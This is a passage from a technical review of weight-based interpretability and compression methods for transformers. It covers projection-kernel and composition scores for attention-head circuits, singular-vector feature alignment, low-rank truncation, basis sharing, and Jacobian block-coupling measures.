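The projection kernel had the highest average in all three models, while the composition score was close to chance in GPT-2 small. Some of the projection kernel's improvement over the composition score comes from leaving out matrices that do not belong to the link being measured. The simplified composition score, which also leaves them out, closes about 30% of the gap in GPT-2 small, 65% in BLOOM and half in Qwen2. The rest of the gap comes from the projection kernel giving every direction equal weight.

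The projection kernel was also less sensitive than the composition score to changes in the weights that leave the model's output the same. Yamagiwa and colleagues took the 20 highest-scoring pairs of heads for each of queries, keys and values. For the projection kernel, 18 of these 60 pairs joined two listed heads, and 17 did after a standard simplification of the weights. For the composition score, the number fell from 3 to 0. We would expect between 3 and 4 by chance.

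### Why finding circuit heads is not finding links

PR-AUC in this test depends on which heads appear in the ranking, not on whether the pairs are known links, so two circuit heads that do not interact count as much as two that do.

For value matrices in GPT-2 small, the projection kernel's PR-AUC was 0.289, compared with 0.409 for linear CKA and 0.428 for Procrustes similarity. Procrustes similarity rotates one matrix to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. In the version Yamagiwa and colleagues use, the rotation acts on the residual stream, so the score would stay the same even if everything the earlier head writes were rotated into directions the later head does not read. Their version of linear CKA has the same property because it compares the heads' internal coordinates.

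So neither measure can detect write-to-read alignment, yet both beat the projection kernel on values. Linear CKA also placed 22 pairs of listed heads among its top 60, compared with 18 for the projection kernel. Both measures mostly connected heads in late layers. Of the 36 heads in the last three layers, 13 (36%) are listed, so favouring these layers alone gives a precision above 0.25.

The other two models provide better evidence for the projection kernel. In these models, the two measures that ignore stream directions scored near or below chance on average, while the projection kernel scored about twice chance. In Qwen2, however, the composition score was better than the projection kernel for values (0.156 against 0.137), and the simplified version was slightly better for keys (0.379 against 0.369).

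A direct test would use pairs with confirmed links as the positives. Yamagiwa and colleagues do not run this test, but their top pairs include several such links. In GPT-2 small, the output of inhibition head 8.10 overlaps strongly with the queries of name-mover 9.6 and of backup name-movers 10.1 and 10.6, which can take over when the main name-movers are disabled. None of these links is in the composition score's top 20. The outputs of previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 also overlap strongly with the keys of induction heads. For this kind of link, Merullo and colleagues found no single component that stood out.

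Other known links do not appear. The overlap between the outputs of duplicate-token or induction heads and the keys of inhibition heads is too small to reach even the top 30. The link from duplicate-token heads to the values of inhibition heads, which uses only two components in Merullo and colleagues' analysis, is also missing from the top 20 for values. Such a narrow link adds little to a sum over 64 directions. If two heads share two directions exactly and the rest are random, the expected projection kernel rises only from 5.33 to about 7.0. The projection kernel is better suited to links that use many directions, and the component scores to links that use one or two.

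### Heads that do the same job

Yamagiwa and colleagues also used same-side similarity to look for heads with the same function. They compared queries with queries, keys with keys, and so on, and counted a pair as correct if both heads belonged to the same class, such as induction heads. The projection kernel had an average PR-AUC of 0.047, compared with 0.013 for the composition score and about 0.001 for chance, which is low because very few pairs belong to the same class. Most of the projection kernel's high-ranking pairs were still wrong.

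The individual results behind the average also differ widely. PR-AUC was 0.685 for the keys of induction heads, and this one result accounts for about half of the average. Induction heads all use their keys to detect the same kind of record, so it makes sense that they read from similar subspaces.

Backup name-mover heads show that heads with similar functions do not need to write to the same place. For these heads, Yamagiwa and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.922 when comparing queries but only 0.332 when comparing outputs. ROC-AUC is the probability that a pair of heads from the same class scores higher than another pair, so the outputs of backup name-movers were usually less alike than those of other pairs. Depth may explain part of this, because the average overlap between the outputs of heads in the same layer falls in later layers.

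### Overlap above the random baseline

The random baseline does not determine which overlaps matter. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the distribution predicted for random subspaces with the observed one for all 16 combinations of query, key, value and output matrices, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was large for pairs of an earlier head's output matrix and a later head's query, key or value matrix, for pairs of the same type, and for pairs of query and key matrices. It was small for most other combinations, including those in which the later head contributed its output matrix.

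This pattern shows that training affects overlap most where one head can supply another's input, where heads read similar inputs, or where they compare queries with keys. But it does not identify which individual pairs are unusual. In GPT-2 small, the projection kernel averages 7.65 across same-type comparisons, about 21 standard deviations above the random mean of 5.33. Nearly any pair could therefore count as statistically significant, which supports Yamagiwa and colleagues' caution about using the formula as a significance test.

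### When a singular vector matches a feature

Merullo and colleagues' method assumes that a single singular vector can correspond to something the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examine when this holds for QK matrices. They define a feature as a direction in the stream that represents a concept and affects what a head attends to. In their QK matrix, the left singular vectors belong to the query side and the right ones to the key side.

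One experiment used a small model with one attention head, trained to represent 20 features in 10 dimensions. The head had to attend to a token when the query token contained one particular feature and the key token contained another. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors matched the two features. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head learned 20 such feature pairs. Each pair matched its own singular vectors, and more important pairs had larger singular values.

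Singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another, so they can match several features only if those features are nearly perpendicular too. In this model, training moved the features apart to reduce interference between them. A theorem covers the simplest case, in which one pair of features determines attention. The trained matrix then has rank 1, and its query-side singular vector points along

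Σ⁻¹x

where x is the query feature and Σ is the sum of ffᵀ over all the features f that can occur in the query token. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, this vector points exactly along x.

A head's singular vectors can tilt away from competing features. Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, and the head should respond only to the first. The formula gives a singular vector along (1, −1), which doesn't respond to the second feature but lies 45° from the first. A singular vector can therefore be right for detecting a feature without pointing in the direction that represents it. In a test with uneven features, covering the range Franco and colleagues estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75.

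In real language models, nobody knows the true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. They split a head's attention score for two tokens into 64 terms, one for each component. If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should dominate. They applied this test to heads in the IOI circuits of Pythia-160M and GPT-2, after subtracting the average score of the other tokens. In most cases, a few terms were enough to reach the total, typically one to four in trained Pythia. The concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so it depended on the directions and not just on the spectrum.

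Some heads had less concentrated scores, and the counts may understate how many directions matter because negative terms can offset positive ones. If the terms are 3, 1 and −2, for example, the first exceeds the total of 2, but the other two still affect that total. Franco and colleagues did not examine features in the real models directly or study how several heads share them. The results make singular vectors reasonable candidates for features, but do not identify what any particular vector represents.

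The largest terms often came from components with some of the smallest singular values. This can happen because a term's size also depends on how strongly the two tokens lie along the component's directions. We therefore cannot tell from the spectrum alone which component controls attention on a given sentence.

### Following up candidates from the weights

Merullo and colleagues started from a weight score instead of a known link when they searched GPT-2 small for components that connect to the queries of name-mover head 9.9. The strongest connection came from component 0 of head 8.3, which was not part of the known circuit. Removing this component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01, so it had almost no effect on this part of the IOI task.

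Head 8.3 might still matter elsewhere. In a test with 84 pairs of short sentences, it gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suited a following verb and 5% to nouns that did not. Adding activity along the component's output direction raised head 9.9's attention from an average of 9% to 12% on the token that 8.3 attended to, but the effect varied between examples. Merullo and colleagues suggest that 8.3 helps the name-mover head attend to relevant words, but they leave the exact interaction for further study.

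The second candidate is head 4.7, which Yamagiwa and colleagues noticed because the projection kernel linked it to many other heads. For each head, they found the later head whose values overlapped most with that head's output, then added up the overlaps for each receiving head. Head 4.7 had the highest total, and it also ranked first in a similar calculation for supplying the keys of later heads. They suspected that it attends to its own position and passes on what it reads there, which would make it an "identity head".

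Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this hypothesis with sequences in which 100 random tokens appeared twice. Head 4.7 gave an average of 36% of its attention to its own position, about 12 times what it would give if it spread its attention evenly. This was the sixth-highest value in the model, but the highest was 97%. The result supports part of the hypothesis, though the head gives most of its attention to other positions. It also doesn't show that later heads depend on 4.7, because the residual stream already carries each token's information forward, as they acknowledge. Disabling the head would test that dependence more directly.

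Weight scores can reduce thousands of possible links to a short list, and single components can suggest which direction to test, but each candidate still has to be tested with an intervention. A single negative result is not conclusive. For example, removing the linking component of head 7.3 had little effect, but three other inhibition heads could still send the signal. When several heads may do the same job, researchers need to disable them together as well as one at a time.

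## Tests that truncate, share or remove weights

Disabling one head or component tests a single link. Engineers who compress language models change much more of the network at once, by deleting the weak directions of every matrix or by making several layers share weights. Deleting weak directions should do little harm if layers with low effective rank don't need them, and layers with similar weights should be able to share one set if they do the same work.

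### Cutting each matrix to its effective rank

Truncating a matrix to rank r means keeping the r terms of its SVD with the largest singular values and deleting the others. An m by n matrix takes mn numbers to store, and r terms take r(m + n), so truncating a 768 by 768 matrix saves space only if r is below 384.

*Spectral Weight Decay* reports that effective rank can be a good choice for r, at least in models trained to have a low effective rank. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, but the spectral version subtracts roughly the same amount from each, so weak directions shrink by a larger proportion. For example, if a matrix has one singular value of 10 and nine of 1, subtracting 0.5 from each reduces the largest by 5% and the others by half, and the effective rank falls from 5.66 to 3.80.

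Compared with training without this decay, a decay strength of 0.7 lowered the final mean effective rank of the 257-million-parameter language model by a factor of 2.17 and raised its loss on held-out text by 1.10%. In a model trained at strength 1, truncating the matrices to their effective rank preserved quality, but truncating them further raised the loss sharply. Stable rank could not have been the threshold, because a single dominant direction can keep it near 1.

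The form of the penalty may explain why effective rank worked so well here. Ordinary weight decay penalises the square of each singular value, so a very weak direction adds almost nothing to the penalty and can remain whether or not the network needs it. The spectral penalty increases by the same amount for each unit of singular value, however weak the direction is. A direction therefore survives only if it lowers the loss by enough to offset the penalty, which makes its singular value a better guide to whether the network uses it.

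In an ordinary model, the same rule may not save any space. A random 768 by 768 matrix has an effective rank of about 618, and storing 618 terms takes 61% more space than storing the whole matrix. When the loss was allowed to rise by up to 4%, the largest model (500 million parameters) could be shrunk by a factor of 1.89 after spectral decay but only 1.14 after ordinary decay. Adding the spectral penalty late also worked poorly. Over 1,000 further training steps, it lowered the effective rank of an ordinary 124-million-parameter model by 15.9% and raised the loss by 2.46%.

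The rule failed for the token embeddings and the output head, which connect the model to its vocabulary. Cutting these matrices to their effective rank sharply reduced quality. They have to distinguish 50,304 tokens, and their weak directions may be needed to predict rare ones.

Input data also improved the choice of what to delete. Plain truncation of a 124-million-parameter model to about 70% of its size raised the loss by 0.036. SVD-LLM, which accounts for the inputs the matrices receive, raised it by 0.020 at nearly the same size.

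### When truncation destroys accuracy

Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, found the opposite in small transformers trained on three tasks at once: adding two numbers, multiplying them and adding their squares, each modulo 97. All 15 networks, spanning three model sizes and five strengths of weight decay, learned to generalise. Xu then truncated every matrix in the transformer layers but left the embeddings and output heads intact. At rank 50, the truncated matrices kept about 88% of the energy, but accuracy was about 1%, the level of guessing. Xu reports that accuracy recovers at around rank 80 to 100, though some networks with weaker weight decay already answered most questions correctly at rank 64.

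The table gives the average accuracy at rank 64. The small and medium models have a width of 128 and the large one 256.

| Weight decay | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 87% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 66% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 38% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 29% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 3% | 8% |

Xu found that the spectra had the same entropy at every strength of weight decay, so no entropy-based measure could have predicted these differences. Xu's explanation is that the solution depends on coordination between matrices, and that weak directions matter because of how other matrices use them.

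Truncating each matrix separately cannot take into account how much the next layer amplifies each direction, so it can delete a direction that is weak in one layer but strong in the product. In the rescaled linear network from the discussion of theory, the first layer has strengths of 0.5 and 1 and the second has strengths of 50 and 1, so together they multiply one coordinate by 25 and the other by 1. Deleting the weaker direction of the first layer removes 20% of that layer's energy but 99.8% of the product's energy.

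However, the experiment does not show that the networks worked this way, because Xu truncated the change in each matrix since the start of training, not the final matrix. Suppose a matrix starts with a strength of 1 in each of 100 directions and ends with a strength of 5 in the first and 0 in the rest. The change is +4 in the first direction and −1 in each of the other 99. If we keep the 50 strongest directions of the change and add them to the starting matrix, 50 directions still have their random starting strength. Their combined energy is 50, twice the 25 in the learned direction. The network then fails because of this leftover noise, even though its final weights have rank 1.

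Several of Xu's results fit this explanation. In the runs whose length Xu reports, weight decay alone, at the stated learning rate, would have shrunk the starting weights to less than 0.2% of their size, so the change must include the removal of nearly all of them. The spectra of the changes also look like noise, with about half of the directions holding 90% of the energy and 77 to 80% holding 99%. For a random square matrix, the figures are 51% and 77%. Stronger weight decay usually leaves smaller learned weights, so the same leftover noise would do more damage, as the table shows.

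The explanation also fits a result from Xu, who treated all the weights of a checkpoint as one long vector and found the main directions in which that vector moved during training. Five directions were enough to restore 93 to 99% accuracy, and the first alone accounted for 90 to 97% of the movement. Shrinking all the starting weights together moves the vector in a single direction, even though it changes every singular value of every matrix.

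Truncating the final weights would test this directly, but Xu reports only truncations of the change in the weights. In the modular-addition network of Yunis and colleagues, most singular values of the final weights were close to zero, so truncating those weights would probably do much less harm. Xu's experiment therefore does not necessarily contradict the result with spectral weight decay, which concerns the complete matrices.

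### Small singular values in language models

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) give better evidence that weak directions can matter. They ranked the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410M by size and split them into ten equal groups. They then deleted the same group from every matrix of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

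Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage for every matrix type. For the query, key and value matrices, the damage fell steadily from the largest tenth to the smallest, as expected if the size of a singular value measures its importance. The attention output matrices were less sensitive overall. But for the two MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting tenths from the middle, so a rule that always removes the smallest singular values first would remove the wrong ones.

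Staats and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the matrices. In a random square matrix, many singular values are near zero, so a small value may not reflect training. In a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns, all the singular values lie between 0.5 and 1.5 times a common scale. A value well below this range must therefore result from training. The read directions of both the unusually weak and the unusually strong terms also matched the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs.

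A weak direction can still produce a large output, because the size of the output is the direction's strength multiplied by the size of the input along it. An input of size 20 along a direction of strength 0.4 produces an output of size 8, while an input of size 1 along a direction of strength 1.5 produces an output of size 1.5. Effective rank counts the first direction less because it depends only on the strengths.

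Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model from Google, to answer yes-or-no questions, and deleted the smallest tenth of singular values either before or after fine-tuning. Deleting them before made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the weak directions. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the network could adapt to the deletion during fine-tuning only when the deletion came first. Some of the difference may therefore come from this chance to adapt rather than from where fine-tuning stored its changes.

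Deleting directions from a weight matrix can damage a network even when those directions contain no learned features. In another experiment, Staats and colleagues trained two networks to classify small photos, keeping the first two layers of one network frozen at their random starting weights. They then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers of each network. The fully trained network's accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50%, while the other's fell from 46% to chance level. Its later layers had adapted to the details of the frozen random weights and depended on them.

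### One set of directions for several layers

*Basis Sharing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses similarity between layers to compress language models. A group of layers shares one set of directions, called a basis. For reading matrices, the method stacks the group's matrices on top of each other, takes a single SVD of the stack and keeps its k leading read directions as the basis. Each layer then stores only its own coefficients, which determine what it does with each direction.

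Suppose two layers have d by d matrices and each reads from r equally strong directions. Compressing them separately takes 4dr numbers. A shared basis of k directions takes dk numbers for the basis and dk for each layer's coefficients, or 3dk in total. For the same storage, k can be 4r/3. If the layers have s directions in common, they use 2r − s directions between them, so a shared basis is worthwhile only if s is at least 2r/3.

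The Gate matrices in Llama-3.1-8B need even more overlap. Each has 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, and the basis belongs to the smaller, input side, so sharing it saves less. Two of these layers would have to share seven eighths of their directions to break even, and complete overlap would save only 11%. Larger groups can save more, but only if all their layers overlap.

A high cosine between leading directions, such as the 0.80 for neighbouring Gate matrices in Llama, is therefore a weak reason to expect savings. Sharing depends on how many directions the layers have in common, and the projection kernel or the effective rank of the stacked matrices describes this better.

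Jeong and colleagues suggest that any sharing method would also have to account for the side on which layers are similar. Based on the pattern they found in Llama, it would need a shared read basis for matrices that read from the residual stream and a shared write basis for those that write to it. For value matrices, it would have to work with their product with the output matrices. They consider it an open question whether following this pattern improves compression.

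Two later methods relax the requirement that all layers use the same directions. *CoSpaDi* (2025) replaces the basis with a larger shared dictionary, and each column of each layer's matrix uses only a few of the dictionary's entries. On Llama-2-7B, with the same groups of layers as Basis Sharing and compression ratios of 0.2 to 0.4, CoSpaDi clearly outperformed both Basis Sharing and methods that compress each layer separately. This suggests that layers can share a set of directions, but that each layer needs a different selection from it. *Learning Fine-grained Parameter Sharing via Sparse Tensor Decomposition* (2024) similarly builds the MLP neurons of several layers as mixtures of shared vectors.

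*Rethinking Parameter Sharing as Graph Coloring for Structured Compression* groups layers for sharing by curvature rather than by the similarity of their weights. Curvature here means how quickly the loss rises when the weights change in different directions, and the method uses it to put the errors from sharing where they do little harm. According to the paper, earlier sharing methods ignore curvature and often lose much of their accuracy at high compression. Two layers with very similar weights can still be poor candidates for sharing if the small difference between them has a large effect on the loss.

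Layers can also share a basis without sharing a computation. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) points out that the model stores the basis once but still applies it separately in every layer. It has to, because each layer receives a different input. In the example with two square matrices, using the saved space for a larger basis (4r/3 directions instead of r) would increase the number of multiplications by a third.

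*xKV* (2025) directly links alignment to compression, but for stored activations instead of weights. A language model generating text caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The leading left singular vectors of these caches align well between neighbouring layers, and the rank needed to compress several layers together, relative to their total size, falls as more layers are grouped. These vectors describe patterns across tokens, not directions in the residual stream. Two layers could therefore have closely aligned caches even if their key matrices read from different directions, as long as the inputs along those directions vary together from token to token.

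### Averaging and deleting similar layers

Averaging two layers' weight matrices gives both layers the same matrix, so their read directions, write directions and signs all have to agree. Sharing only a read basis is less restrictive because each layer keeps its own coefficients and can write in different directions. Signs matter for averaging because the matrices A and −A have an absolute cosine of 1 for both read and write directions, but their average is zero.

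Jeong and colleagues took three of their 16-layer networks that classify handwritten digits and replaced the matrices of layers 1 and 2 with their mean. They did the same for layers 3 and 4 and so on, then tested the networks without further training.

| Activation | Similarity of leading read directions | Similarity of leading write directions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
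| ReLU | 0.96 | 0.94 | 97.6% | 91.9% |
| Tanh | 0.86 | 0.05 | 96.3% | 77.1% |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 96.4% | 66.0% |

The networks with more similar read directions lost less accuracy, as expected. But the comparison includes only three networks, each trained once, and they differ in more than similarity. Averaging the ReLU network's layers may do little harm because nearly all of the input to its ReLUs is negative, so many layers add little to the stream. The ranking also depends on the measure. When all read directions are weighted by their squared singular values, networks of the same design score 0.25 with ReLU, 0.28 with tanh and 0.07 with leaky ReLU. By that measure, the tanh network should have lost the least accuracy.

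This experiment also compares different networks, whereas someone compressing a model has to choose between pairs of layers inside it. To test whether similarity scores help with that choice, one could average one pair of layers at a time in a single model and compare the increase in loss with the pair's score. The scores would have to predict the increase better than simpler measures, such as the layers' depth or how much each layer changes the stream. Pairs from the clusters that Min and Wang found with DOCS would be natural ones to include.

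Researchers have had more success deleting whole layers. Jeong and colleagues report that Gromov and colleagues removed up to half of a language model's layers with minimal loss of performance. Jeong and colleagues leave open whether similarity makes these layers removable.

A layer can be removable without resembling its neighbours. If we multiply a layer's writing matrix by 0.001, the layer adds almost nothing to the residual stream, and we can safely delete it. But the matrix's effective rank, singular vectors and cosines with other layers stay the same. Conversely, two identical layers can both be necessary. If each adds 5 to the same entry of the stream, deleting one halves their combined contribution unless we also double the output of the other.

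### The same block used many times

Some transformers use the same weights at every depth. *Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing* (2026) names as early examples the Universal Transformer, which applies one transformation repeatedly, and ALBERT, a language model that shares its weights across layers to save memory. If we treat each pass through the repeated block as a layer, all the layers have the same effective rank, and every same-side similarity score is at its maximum.

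The passes still do different work because each one starts from the output of the one before. Suppose the stream has three entries, and the block simultaneously adds the third entry to the second and the second to the first. Starting from (0, 0, 1), the first pass gives (0, 1, 1) and the second gives (1, 2, 1). Information from the third entry reaches the first entry only on the second pass, so it would never arrive if we deleted that pass because its weights were identical to those of the first pass.

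Only write-to-read alignment gives some indication of this. The block writes to the first and second entries and reads the second and third, so the next pass can read one of the two directions it writes. A same-side comparison only confirms that the weights are identical. The repeated layers that Min and Wang found in Yi-1.5-9B-Chat are a real example, since their weights matched closely but their outputs did not.

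The order in which a model reuses its weights also affects what it computes. *Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing* keeps the shared layers as they are and changes how the model repeats them, grouping neighbouring layers into blocks that run several times. Take the earlier matrices A, which reads the second axis and writes to the first at strength 5, and B, which does the reverse. In a plain linear network, applying A twice and then B twice gives zero for every input, because A writes to the first axis but reads only the second. Applying A, B, A and B in turn multiplies the second coordinate by 625. Both networks contain the same four matrices, so they have the same average effective rank and the same average similarity over all pairs.

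*A Comprehensive Survey of Compression Algorithms for Language Models* (2024) reports that models lose accuracy when they share all their weights across depth, and that later work therefore shares weights only within groups of layers. *Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing* similarly notes that reusing a single layer can limit what the model represents at different depths. Different depths evidently benefit from different weights, even though a single block can perform different computations on each pass.

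## Comparisons with measures that use data

Repeated blocks can perform different functions even though their weights are identical, so researchers also use comparisons that include data. The simplest methods weight each direction of a matrix by how much the activations vary along it. Others trace a small change through a whole layer or measure how much one connection affects the model's predictions.

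### Where weights and activations disagree

A strong connection between two heads has no effect if no signal passes through it. Suppose one head writes along a direction that a later head reads with strength 10. If the first head's inputs have no component along the direction it reads to produce that output, nothing passes between the heads, but the connection still raises their composition score.

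Normalisation and nonlinear functions also change how much of a signal reaches later layers. Most transformers rescale the stream to a fixed length before each layer reads it. If an early head adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 10, the next layer receives the vector at a tenth of the normalised length. If the stream later grows to length 100, a layer with the same reading matrix receives the vector at only a hundredth of that length.

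One path can cancel another's effect. An attention head may add 5 along some direction, and an MLP may subtract 5 along it before the next layer reads the residual stream. The weights on each path are large, but the next layer receives no net change along that direction.

Comparing activations can mislead in the opposite way because, as Min and Wang point out, residual connections make activations similar across layers even when the weights differ. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 2. The cosine between the stream before and after the layer is 10/√104, or about 0.98. If ten layers each add such a vector, all perpendicular to one another, the cosine between the first and last states is still about 0.85.

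Comparing only what each layer adds excludes what the skip connection carries forward. But neighbouring layers still receive nearly the same inputs, so their outputs may be correlated even if their weights are unrelated.

### Weighting a head's directions by data

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use data to compare the OV matrices of attention heads. They studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and wanted to know whether several heads that attend to the previous token copy the same information from it. Their calculation has four steps:

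1. Collect the vectors that enter the attention layer, subtract their average, and find the perpendicular axes along which they vary, together with the amount of variation along each.
2. Multiply each head's OV matrix by these axes and amounts. This stretches the directions in which the data vary and shrinks those in which they don't.
3. Multiply the transpose of the weighted matrix by the matrix itself to describe what the head reads, and the matrix by its transpose to describe what it writes.
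4. Compare two heads by multiplying the corresponding entries of these products, adding up the results and dividing by both Frobenius norms. This gives a score from 0 to 1 for each side.

The weighting can change which heads look alike. Suppose the data have variance 100 along direction a and 1 along each of b and c. One head reads a and b, a second reads a and c, and a third reads b and c, all with strength 1. Every pair has a read similarity of 0.5 before weighting. After weighting, the first two heads score 0.9999 and the other pairs score 0.007, because nearly all the variation that reaches the first two heads comes from a.

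The weighted read score is in fact an activation measure. If C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the score for two OV matrices W and W′ equals

‖W′CWᵀ‖_F² / (‖WCWᵀ‖_F ‖W′CW′ᵀ‖_F)

This score is the linear CKA between the vectors that the two matrices produce from the same inputs. Like linear CKA applied to the weights, it is 1 for any two full-sized orthogonal matrices. It doesn't include the attention pattern, which determines how each head mixes these vectors across tokens.

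Two random heads in this model have an average unweighted similarity of 128/(768 + 128 + 1), or 0.143, where 768 is the width of the stream and 128 is the width of a head. This chance level rises when the data vary in few directions. If the data varied equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, the same formula would give 128/(100 + 128 + 1), or 0.56. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore simulate a separate baseline by weighting random matrices with the real data.

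They applied the measure to the attention heads in layer 1, most of which attend to the previous token to some extent. The read similarities were close to or slightly below the random baseline, and the write similarities were close to or slightly above it. They call these effects very weak and tentatively conclude that the heads collect different information from the previous token.

Trained heads can score below the baseline because their spectra are more uneven than those of random matrices, even if the heads do not avoid each other's directions. Without weighting, the expected score for two unrelated heads with equally uneven spectra is the participation ratio of their squared singular values, divided by the width. The participation ratio is about 110 for the random matrices in the baseline. If it were 50 for trained heads, their chance level would be 0.065 instead of 0.143.

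The OV matrices of heads 1 and 2 were more alike than those of random heads, but after weighting by the data, the two heads seemed to write to quite different subspaces. Their raw similarity may lie along directions in which the data hardly vary. However, the raw score compares whole matrices, while the weighted scores compare each side separately, which could also explain the difference. Calculating the same score with and without weighting would be a cleaner test.

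The choice of data can also limit the comparison to one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into many rank-1 parts, only a few of which are necessary on any given input. One part of the key matrix matters mainly on punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which make up about 16% of all tokens. When they weighted the comparison using only these tokens, the heads' read subspaces were still not very similar, but their write subspaces overlapped somewhat more than those of random heads.

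Bushnaq and colleagues first subtract the average input, which also removes any component that is the same for every token. Such a component might explain some of the similarity between neighbouring layers of Llama. They compared heads within one layer, so it would be useful to apply the weighting to heads in different layers.

The same weighting gives a data-based form of effective rank. If a matrix responds equally to ten input directions, its effective rank is 10. If the data vary equally along two of those directions and not at all along the others, the effective rank of the weighted matrix is 2.

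### How blocks respond to small changes

Weighting the inputs is not enough for MLPs and attention patterns because, unlike OV matrices, they are nonlinear. The Jacobian is more suitable because it depends on which neurons are active at a particular input and how normalisation rescales the residual stream.

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, compared the Jacobians of blocks in image classifiers with skip connections. They left out the contribution of the skip connection, which would otherwise make all blocks look similar. In trained networks, the leading read and write directions of each block aligned with each other and with those of other blocks. The directions did not align at the start of training, or in trained networks without skip connections. The aligned subspace had more dimensions when the classifier distinguished more classes.

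The strongest singular value of block i was close to 1/i once the alignment had begun. This explains another of their observations, that a single image moves through the network in equal steps along a line. Suppose a vector of length 1 lies along the common direction. The first block multiplies its length by 1 + 1, giving 2, the second by 1 + 1/2, giving 3, and the third by 1 + 1/3, giving 4, so each block adds 1 to the length.

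Li and Papyan also prove that aligned directions can be optimal when there are two classes and training can choose the Jacobians freely. In this solution, all blocks are equally strong, so the signal grows by a constant factor in each block instead of in equal steps. The penalty on large weights favours equal strengths. For example, two blocks of strength 1 multiply a signal by (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4, and their squared strengths sum to 2. If only one block acts, it needs a strength of 3 to multiply the signal by 4, and the sum is 9.

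These results are more direct evidence of shared computation than a comparison of weights, because they show that many blocks make the same kind of change to the same image. However, Li and Papyan used strong weight decay and report that it strengthens the alignment, so networks trained with ordinary settings may align less.

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, extended the method to more than 30 language models. For each block and token, they calculate how the vector that the block adds to the stream changes with the token's incoming vector. They then take the SVD of this Jacobian and compare two blocks using

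A = U′ᵀJV′

where J is the Jacobian of one block, and U′ and V′ hold the K leading write and read directions of the other. If both blocks have the same directions in the same order, A is a diagonal matrix containing the K largest singular values of J, which are s₁ to s_K. The coupling score measures how close A is to this matrix, S:

coupling = 1 − ‖A − S‖_F / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K)

The score is high only if the read and write directions agree and have the same pairing and sign. It can therefore distinguish a block that strengthens a signal from one that cancels it, which absolute cosines cannot do.

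But by this formula, unrelated blocks do not score zero. If they have no directions in common, A is zero and the coupling is

1 − √(s₁² + … + s_K²) / (s₁ + … + s_K)

This is 0.68 for ten equal singular values, and 0.45 for one singular value of 10 and nine of 1. Two coupling scores can therefore differ because of the shape of the spectrum as well as the directions.

Aubry and colleagues found coupling across depth in trained models but not in untrained ones. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, the average coupling over ten leading directions started low and kept increasing during training, while accuracy improved at a similar rate. The coupling also became more pronounced between neighbouring layers. By contrast, in the transformer that Yunis and colleagues trained, the alignment between successive weight matrices appeared early and then weakened.

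They also found coupling between different tokens in the same text, so the leading directions of a block's response must be partly independent of the input. This makes it more plausible that the weights alone could reveal those directions. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) generalises the coupling method to compare the main write directions of Jacobians and reports similarities of around 0.5 across layers.

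### Why the link with benchmark scores is limited

Aubry and colleagues plotted each model's average coupling against its benchmark score, and a straight line explained 80% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.8). Coupling predicted the scores better than parameter count, number of layers or width did.

The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹ implies a sample of roughly 25 models if it comes from an ordinary linear regression. The p-value is valid only if the models are independent, but many belong to the same families and share training data and methods, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

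Training length could explain part of the correlation. In Aubry and colleagues' list of models, Pythia 6.9B trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and scores 39.3, while Llama-3 8B trained on 15 trillion and scores 62.4. Coupling increases during training, so models trained for longer may have both higher coupling and better scores. The comparison with size, depth and width does not address this.

The number of directions, K, may also affect the result. In the main plot, K is a tenth of the model's width. For unrelated blocks with equal singular values, the formula gives 0.89 at width 768 and 0.97 at width 8,192. Width alone cannot explain the result, because it predicts the benchmark scores less well than coupling does, but differences in the spectra might contribute.

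Aubry and colleagues found a similar relation between coupling and accuracy in three vision transformers trained on small photos, with an R² of 0.93. The data points come from successive checkpoints of the three networks. Coupling and accuracy both rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

Even without these problems, a correlation across models would not identify which layers share work, because each model contributes one average over all its pairs of layers. An average of 0.7 could mean that every pair scores 0.7, or that half score 0.9 and half score 0.5.

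High coupling also does not mean that a layer can be removed, since even two identical layers can both be necessary. Aubry and colleagues suggest that coupling explains why engineers can merge or remove blocks with little damage. One could test this, as suggested earlier for weight similarity, by merging one pair of layers at a time and checking whether coupling predicts the damage.

### Including the skip connection

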